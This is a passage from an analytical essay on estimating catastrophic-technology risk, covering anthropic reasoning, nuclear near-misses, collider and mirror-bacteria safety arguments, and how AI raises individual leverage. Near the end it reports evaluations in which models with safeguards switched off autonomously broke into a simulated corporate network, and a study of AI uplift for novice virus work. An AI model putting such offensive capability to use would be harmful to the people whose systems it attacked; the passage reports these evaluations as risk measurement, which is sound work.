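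The ice-nine argument is most convincing for a substance that water would readily turn into, because crystals grow by themselves once they start. It is much weaker for anything that needs many unlikely steps in the right order. No atomic bomb formed by chance in billions of years on Earth, but physicists built one within seven years of the discovery of fission. The argument is more useful where much the same events already happen naturally, as with cosmic rays, which cause collisions like those in particle colliders. Nielsen does not suggest that a lethal form of water is likely.

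On his imagined planet of magnesium sands, both kinds of record would mislead. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, but magnesium burns hot enough to break the gas down, releasing oxygen that keeps the fire going. If the planet's chemists had carried out a million experiments without seeing a flame, the rule of succession would give the next experiment a 99.9999 per cent chance of being safe. That might be a fair estimate for another experiment of the same kind, but it would be worthless for the first experiment to combine oxygen with an intense spark.

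If chemists ran a million experiments without oxygen and saw nothing burn, the results would fit "nothing burns" and "nothing burns without oxygen" equally well. To tell the two claims apart safely, the chemists would need a theory of combustion, from which they could also learn how to start a fire. Humanity's record of surviving new technology has a similar limitation, because most of it comes from a time when individuals had little destructive power and no help from AI.

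### The anthropic shadow

People can only observe a history in which no catastrophe has killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. The shadow covers events so severe and so recent that no one would be alive to find them in the record. They wrote mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and thought that deep history offers few statistics on man-made ones. But if the selection effect makes the record of asteroid impacts a less reliable guide to risk, it should do the same to the record of inventions.

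The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens in a given period with probability P, and if it happens, humans survive with probability Q. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share that contains an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this share is 1 in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their past. This factor grows as Q gets smaller. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, the researchers conclude that estimates of its probability based on history deserve no confidence.

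Max Tegmark and Bostrom had described the same selection effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). In a shorter companion piece, they argued that if intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out even the possibility that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 1,000 years.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. He imagines two investigators, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who both study the Earth's eruptions. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can treat the planet's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions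 are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. The only difference is that each knows which investigator they are, and that is not evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

Thomas accepts that if the true probability is one half, survivors will typically find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods. But survivors who find that frequency should not conclude that the true probability is one half, because that would ignore how unlikely they were to survive if eruptions were that common.

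Suppose Jack looks back over 11 periods and finds one eruption, which was not fatal. He compares an eruption rate of one in two periods with a rate of one in 11, and again takes the chance of surviving an eruption to be one tenth. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14 per cent at the higher rate and 39 per cent at the lower rate, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a history with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Jack would get the same answer if he ignored the danger of extinction and just counted eruptions.

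Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Someone could restore the anthropic shadow by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that each observer should reason as if chosen at random from all observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is hard to say what "the same stage" would mean on another planet, or why that would be the right group to reason from.

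If Thomas is right, survival counts as ordinary evidence. On one model he discusses, the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed favour an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over a risk of about 1 in 14,000 a year by a million to one. But for almost all of that time, nobody had a technology that could threaten the species, so those years provide little evidence about the risk from inventions. Without the shadow, we can take the record of invention at face value, but the limits set by the rule of succession and by differences between draws still apply.

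### Luck and nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. On the simplest analysis, 81 years without nuclear war are far more likely if the annual risk is low than if it is high.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 0.004% |
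| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

The quiet years are strong evidence against the first two rows, but they barely distinguish between the last two, which have very different long-run consequences. After 81 quiet years, the chance of another 81 is about 50 per cent by the rule of succession.

People might learn more from near-misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov is said to have prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The former airman John Bordne has claimed that, a day later, Captain William Bassett refused a mistaken order to launch nuclear missiles from Okinawa, though other veterans deny this. Bostrom notes that scholars still disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war, and that some think avoiding it took a good deal of luck.

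An online essay, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, tries to measure how lucky the world has been to avoid nuclear war. It reports that other fields have about 100 close calls for every accident. If each nuclear close call had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would be 82 per cent over 20 close calls, 37 per cent over 100 and 0.7 per cent over 500. The essay assumes that many more close calls happened than anyone knows about, and concludes that nuclear war was very probable and that people live in an unlikely world where it didn't happen.

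The recorded number of close calls is probably too low. A commenter on the online post *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years but that other nuclear states are less open. Close calls are also hard to recognise in released files.

The 1 per cent figure is much less secure. Nuclear forces may have more safeguards than the fields the ratio comes from, and some close calls may show that those safeguards work. 500 close calls without a war would be good evidence that the chance of war per call was well below 1 per cent. Inferring extraordinary luck requires holding the 1 per cent fixed and ignoring what happened, which is the mistake Thomas finds in the anthropic shadow.

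Selection could not explain much of the luck anyway. A participant in the discussion *nuclear war anthropics* observes that a nuclear war could have destroyed most of the United States and the Soviet Union and still left survivors elsewhere. Those survivors could look back on the war, so people learn something from finding no such war in their past. The same participant advises looking for explanations more probable than a miracle before accepting that a miracle saved the world.

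The record of survival so far concerns the danger of living with existing technology. It is some evidence that governments can keep a small number of weapons under control for a few decades, but it doesn't show whether the next discovery will be as expensive and difficult to use as the atomic bomb was.

### Silent skies

Other civilisations could in principle supply a larger sample. If technological civilisations are common and usually last, some should be old enough to have left visible signs across the galaxy, but astronomers have found none. In a 1978 passage that Nielsen quotes, Carl Sagan described the temptation to conclude either that humanity is among the first such civilisations or that all of them destroy themselves before they get much further, but he thought such despair "quite premature".

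The absence of visible neighbours is ambiguous evidence, because we would see them only if many civilisations arose and enough of them lasted. Suppose that a billion planets in the galaxy are suitable for life. If one in a billion produces a technological civilisation, humanity should expect to be alone however safe technology is. If one in 1,000 does, a million civilisations have arisen, and fewer than about one in a million can have lasted long enough to become visible.

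How worrying the silence is therefore depends on one's prior beliefs. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that civilisations are common rather than rare and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that they usually perish rather than last. If lasting civilisations would be visible, silence rules out only the combination of common and lasting. The other three combinations remain equally likely, so the probability that civilisations usually perish rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. If the person had given only a 1 per cent chance that civilisations are common, it would rise to just 50.25 per cent.

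Even a strong inference of this kind would not identify the cause, because civilisations might die from natural disasters, or they might survive but stay at home or be hard to detect. Silence also has little bearing on Bostrom's lower threshold, because a civilisation that lost 15 per cent of its population could recover and spread later. Under these assumptions, the silence can make black balls seem more likely or leave their probability almost unchanged, but it cannot make them seem less likely. Discovering one very old technological civilisation would be more encouraging, because it would prove that long survival is possible, though not that it is usual or that humans would manage it.

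## Examining technologies before they are built

Past inventions are weak evidence about the next one, so the alternative is to study inventions before anyone builds them. Investigators choose a possible technology, model how it might cause a disaster, put an upper limit on the chance that it will, and then decide whether it should be built.

Nobody can examine every technology before it is built, so someone has to choose which ones to examine. Bostrom thinks the risk of accidental devastation is usually negligible, but that it could be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates historically unprecedented conditions. The atomic bomb, the particle collider and the mirror-image bacterium all fit that description, and scientists have examined each for world-ending dangers, using very different kinds of evidence.

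### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei fused with one another. Each fusion would release energy and heat the air around it, which might react in turn until the whole atmosphere had burned. But very hot air also radiates energy quickly, and if it loses energy faster than the reactions supply it, the burning stops.

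Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up this comparison in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. Physicists at Los Alamos had satisfied themselves before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, probably by similar reasoning. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that two nuclei would react whenever they came into contact. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. In their summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, they concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". At the highest temperatures, losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but heating enough air that much would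 have required a bomb far larger than any then under consideration.

Because the three had exaggerated throughout, they only needed to be sure which of two quantities was larger, not to have accurate figures. They were less sure about what they might have left out. At the end of the report they allowed a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going, and they asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, had no such doubts. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

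In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have to be different for the planet to burn. They found that the oceans would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and that igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatonnes, some 400,000 times the largest ever tested. Such an answer is more reassuring than a bare probability because it shows how far the real world is from the danger.

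### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 yielded 15 megatonnes. Its designers had expected 6, with a range of 4 to 8. They understood the underlying physics, but an ingredient they had treated as inert supplied much of the energy. Fallout sickened people on the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) quotes an American weapons designer: "We didn't know what the hell we were doing." Five weeks later, another bomb in the same series yielded 0.11 megatonnes instead of the expected 1, which was also outside its designers' range.

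Predicting a yield is much harder than showing that energy losses exceed gains, so these failures don't mean that the atmosphere calculation was equally unreliable. But at Castle Bravo the physicists overlooked a reaction, and pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen could not have protected against that kind of mistake. The yield was also 2.5 times the prediction, an error larger than the narrowest margin in the 1946 report, though that margin already included assumptions that greatly exaggerated the danger.

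### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such mistakes mean for very small probabilities. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The probability that people should act on also has to cover the case in which it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

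The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report's figure were exactly zero, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

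| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Only the last row supports the report's figure. Using that row requires knowing that the disaster would have a one in a billion chance of happening even if the argument failed, in which case the argument would add little.

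The true flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers checked all of them as closely as they check those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Physicists are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many orders of magnitude lower.

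An argument can contain mistakes of theory, modelling or calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is over 100 times older, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity keeps it warm. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the theory was fine but the model was too narrow. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a mistake of calculation, because one team's software used imperial units while another's expected metric ones. The theory, model and calculation must all be right, so if each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the whole argument is 99.7 per cent reliable.

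Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above it. Their own argument could also be flawed, but they say that even someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise that estimate to about one in ten million.

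The risks that remain after each review add up, making near-certainty harder to keep. If each review leaves a one-in-a-million risk, civilisation can adopt about 1,000 technologies and keep a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. If the remaining risk is one in 100,000, the limit is about 100.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, which packs a lot of energy into a tiny space. Critics have worried about three possible disasters:

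- Vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and probably make life impossible wherever it reached.
- Strange matter. A small clump of an exotic kind of matter might convert every nucleus it met, until it had converted the whole Earth.
- Black holes. A microscopic black hole might swallow the planet if it failed to evaporate.

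The main reply to fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth is that cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can supply, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying the Moon. This evidence makes colliders about the best case for examining technologies before they are built. No comparable evidence existed for the first atomic bomb.

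The argument still needed several corrections. A cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so any dangerous debris would fly off at great speed and might pass harmlessly through the target. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the debris could be slow enough to stay. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, looked instead at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow their debris, which would end up inside new stars. The physicists used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the collider had a chance of less than 2 in a billion per year of producing a dangerous clump of strange matter. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being mistaken, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million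 times the calculated annual risk.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had another gap because it ignored the selection effect. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they tried to close this gap with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's survival. None of the solar system's planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and very old stars are common.

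Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, since it destroys observers at the moment they could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay kept destroying whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as RHIC to cause such a catastrophe, which gave an upper limit of one in a trillion per year on the risk from colliders.

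The physicist Adrian Kent rejected this argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. A planet's formation date is evidence about catastrophes only if earlier catastrophes would have stopped the planet from forming. An asteroid or a stray black hole would not have done so, because it would not have stayed in place for billions of years until the planet formed. This objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would have left nowhere for a planet to form, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on formation dates mainly for that case. That version acknowledges Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in the first. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. The Brookhaven physicists had said that on the most cautious assumptions natural collisions were only 10 times as dangerous as the collider, not 1,000. Nobody had shown that the chance of those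 assumptions being right was anywhere near as small as one in a trillion.

In his argument about the anthropic shadow, Thomas claims that survival counts as ordinary evidence. If he is right, the original argument never had the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom set out to fix. Specialists therefore disagree about whether the flaw existed, as well as about whether the repair works. Their disagreement doesn't make colliders dangerous, but it makes trusting such an argument to one part in a trillion hard to justify.

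Safety reviewers for the much larger Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, took a better approach to black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each needed only if the one before it failed. They argued first that several theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate at once. Second, if the black holes lasted, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have lodged in the Earth, which has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter within the planet's lifetime or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

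Suppose each of these three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared mistake that undermines all three would make that outcome about a thousand times more likely. Giddings and Mangano's arguments draw partly on different physics, which makes a shared mistake less likely, though the same two people wrote all of them.

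*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10^-40, but argues that the chance of an error in such a figure is far larger than the figure itself. When Ord presented his own analysis, Mangano was furious. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis applied only to experiments that could end humanity. He and his colleagues also discuss dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out.

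Colliders lie between a pencil and an untested bomb, because physicists have at least described ways they might do harm. Most of the dispute is about the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the LHC may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, and its safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that a mistake in a safety paper doesn't create a dangerous particle. The particle would still have to exist, last and attract matter, while leaving intact everything astronomers can see. That seems to justify a figure well below 0.15 per cent, but probably not one as low as one in a billion.

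Even if people agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, they would still have to decide how low is acceptable. Kent had raised this problem earlier, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. According to a 1959 account, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that limit allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths. Tegmark and Bostrom called a risk of one in a trillion per year "reassuringly small". If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, that risk amounts to less than one expected death a century. But if future people count too, and ten thousand trillion of them would otherwise live, for example, it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Kent thinks future generations have to count, so he does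 not find the figure reassuring.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same set of forms, and its DNA, for instance, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has built one yet, and biologists estimate that making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

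In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make a mirror bacterium. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that people's antibodies would not work against such a bacterium, and animals' antibodies might not either. Antibiotics might be useless, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild species with little to stop it.

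This case is harder to assess than the other two. The biologists cannot compare two rates, as the physicists did for burning air, and they have no natural experiment like cosmic rays. The absence of mirror bacteria in nature is no more reassuring than the absence of natural atomic bombs was. The most direct test would be to make the organism and see what it did, but the warning is against making it.

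But a warning doesn't need to be nearly as certain as an assurance of safety. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the biologists are right about how defenceless other life would be, and that if they are, a release would have a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilisation. The overall risk from a release is then 1 per cent, which is plenty of reason not to make a living mirror cell, given how few benefits it has of its own. The promising medical uses come from individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and which drug makers can produce without mirror cells.

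Deciding where research should stop is harder. Research on mirror molecules and attempts to build ordinary cells from scratch are both useful, but progress in both brings a mirror cell closer. The first warnings date from 1992, yet Ireland notes that the EU, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects afterwards, some as recently as 2019. Since the *Science* article, scientists seem to have largely turned against creating mirror life, and Ireland knows of no group still trying. At the end of 2025 an international body of experts, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, warned that other research might accidentally make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board said that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, and that falling costs could allow more people to attempt the rest.

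Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Governments are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* to give officials a common set of facts, and the guide still described the policy discussions as "emerging". No laboratory has to follow the warnings and reports published so far. Existing rules may not fit mirror cells either. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on the type of organism or its genetic sequence works poorly for engineered cells that fall between the categories, and a mirror cell would presumably be an extreme example.

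Even so, this is so far the most encouraging of the three cases for anyone hoping to avoid black balls, because the warning came well before anyone could make a mirror bacterium, and most of the researchers best placed to make one are arguing against it.

### Whether AI could survey the rest

Ćirković wants to do the same for technology in general. He argues that people should look into the urn, identify the black balls and leave them there. He proposes a map like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show the earlier inventions each new one requires. Part of the map would come from exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. He expects such forecasts to rely increasingly on methods that need a lot of computing power.

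He believes such a map is possible because engineers develop technology in steps, each of which they can explain in terms of what they already have. A good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every detail of tens of thousands of parts. He admits that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only a weak connection to current knowledge, and that dangers that work through society would be especially hard to foresee. But experts have wrongly declared many things impossible, and he thinks the sceptics must prove that mapping is impossible.

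That is a fair reason to start on a map, but near-certainty requires whoever says the urn is safe to show that the map leaves nothing out. The mechanic also has the advantage of working on a machine that people designed.

The speed at which AI now does research makes the project less fanciful than it would have been a few years ago. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI can also check old work. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reported that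 its agents took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into one that a computer could verify, and found errors, mostly minor, in the process.

In Ord and colleagues' terms, a computer-checked proof of the mathematics in a safety argument can practically eliminate mistakes of calculation, but not mistakes of theory or modelling. Suppose each kind of mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the argument flawed, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The combined risk from these mistakes is then about three in a million, and a perfect proof of the mathematics would reduce it to about two in a million.

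The Navier–Stokes result illustrates the difference. The agents proved that the equations allow a fluid to reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Real water will not do that, because it consists of molecules and the equations stop describing it long before that point. Similarly, a proof that no reaction in a model can ignite the atmosphere would offer little assurance if the model left out the reaction that mattered. The designers of Castle Bravo wrongly assumed that one ingredient was inert, and no proof checker could have caught that mistake. AI may help find such errors by suggesting rival models or identifying which measurements to make, but someone still has to make the measurements.

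A survey also has to catch nearly every black ball. If an AI system examined a million possible technologies, 10 of them black balls, and recognised each black ball 99 per cent of the time, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding all 10, assuming its mistakes were independent. To raise that chance to 99.9 per cent, it would have to recognise each one 99.99 per cent of the time. If it also raised a false alarm over 1 per cent of the harmless technologies, people would have to investigate about 10,000 of them along with the few black balls. The survey would still miss any technology that no person or system had thought to list, and no list could hold every possible design.

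### Finding what nobody should find

The most serious problem with searching for black balls is that recognising one reliably probably requires enough understanding to write it down. A successful search would therefore produce a list of the most dangerous ideas in existence. Anyone who stole the list would already know where to look, which is the hardest part of the work.

Whether the search is worth that risk depends largely on what people can do with a discovery. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will stumble on a particular black ball within the next 50 years. If a survey finds it now, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the secret leaks, the chance of a leak within 50 years is about 64 per cent. The search has more than tripled the danger. But if the discovery lets people build a defence within five years, the chance of a leak before the defence is ready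 is only about 10 per cent, and the search has halved the danger. On these figures, the risks with and without the search are equal if the defence takes about 11 years to build. For a dominant recipe, which has no defence, searching would make things worse unless the warning helped people to steer research away from it.

Biologists could safely publish their warning about mirror life because nobody was close to making it. The article may have given a few people the idea, but they would still need decades of difficult work, and scientists and funders who might have done that work without realising the danger now know to avoid it. A similar article revealing an easy way to make nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe. Investigators don't know in advance which kind of danger they will find, so they would have to decide how to handle a discovery before they start looking. They could study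 broad classes of danger without producing working designs, or put most of their effort into defences that work against many threats.

They could also keep the whole search secret, but then fewer people would check it. According to Nautilus, the report on igniting the atmosphere stayed classified until 1973, so for 27 years outside physicists could not look for the "less simple" kind of burning that worried its authors. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could criticise the arguments about RHIC because Brookhaven had published them. Secrecy therefore raises the chance that a safety argument contains a flaw nobody has noticed, and that chance is already the largest part of the remaining risk.

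## Whether AI that empowers individuals raises or lowers confidence

Even a complete map of dangerous technologies would not show how many people could use each one. That number depends on individual leverage, which is how much one person or small group can change the world with the tools available. AI is increasing this leverage. That might lower confidence in survival, because more people could cause a disaster, but it might raise confidence if many people have that power for years and no disaster follows.

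### What one person can now do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory whether AI gives beginners dangerous skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that doctors use in gene therapy. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet.

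Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that we can learn very little from this comparison. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would finish with AI and 19 per cent without. With the numbers they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

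Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent kept human cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

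These models are well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, someone acting alone would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain all the materials and combine the separate tasks into a working whole, none of which anyone in the study had to do.

The evidence on hacking is more recent and much more striking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested three OpenAI models on it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

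The models had to take control of the computers in the fictional company's research division without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. At the median price, a person with $10,000 could pay for 59 attempts.

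The conditions favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and that one of the standard Windows protections was off. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

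OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, its highest category. By OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not manage to attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because a network with nobody defending it is not fully hardened.

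### Twice as many software flaws

If AI already gave attackers a decisive advantage, the damage should show up in the figures for software flaws. Far more flaws have been recorded in 2026 than in any previous year. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites a count of 97,664 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which counted just over 100,000, thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase, but estimates that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of flaws, the same share as before.

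With twice as many flaws, a steady 1.4 per cent share means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 instead of 670. Other counts show smaller increases. Cisco Talos, another security group, found that published flaws had risen 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), a rise of about two-thirds in the yearly rate.

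Both numbers in the ratio are also unreliable. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations file records. The count of exploited flaws can be too low. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the program, and Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within a day. None of the five was on the US government's list.

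In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The later figures fit that view reasonably well. Attacks have increased, but much less than the new supply of flaws would allow. This could be because defenders are keeping up, or because the number of would-be attackers has grown more slowly than the number of ways to attack.

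### Why confidence might fall

A technology that is harmless when ten people can use it may be a black ball when a billion can. Let N be the number of people able to use it, q the chance that any one of them tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes per year is then N × q × s. If q is one in a million and s is one in ten, ten people would cause one catastrophe every million years on average, and a billion people would cause 100 a year. These values are illustrative, and the real value of q is much disputed.

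AI can raise N by giving more people the ability, and s by helping them past the steps where most would fail. It may also change what kind of person has the ability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that people able to cause mass death have rarely wanted to. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually trained for years and has a career to lose. AI could give a similar ability to people without that training or career.

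If 30,000 specialists knew how to do something terrible, and one in 100 million of them would try it in a given year, there would be one attempt about every 3,300 years. If AI gave the same ability to three billion people, of whom one in a million would try each year, there would be 3,000 attempts a year, ten million times as many. The larger number of people accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the larger share motivated to try accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

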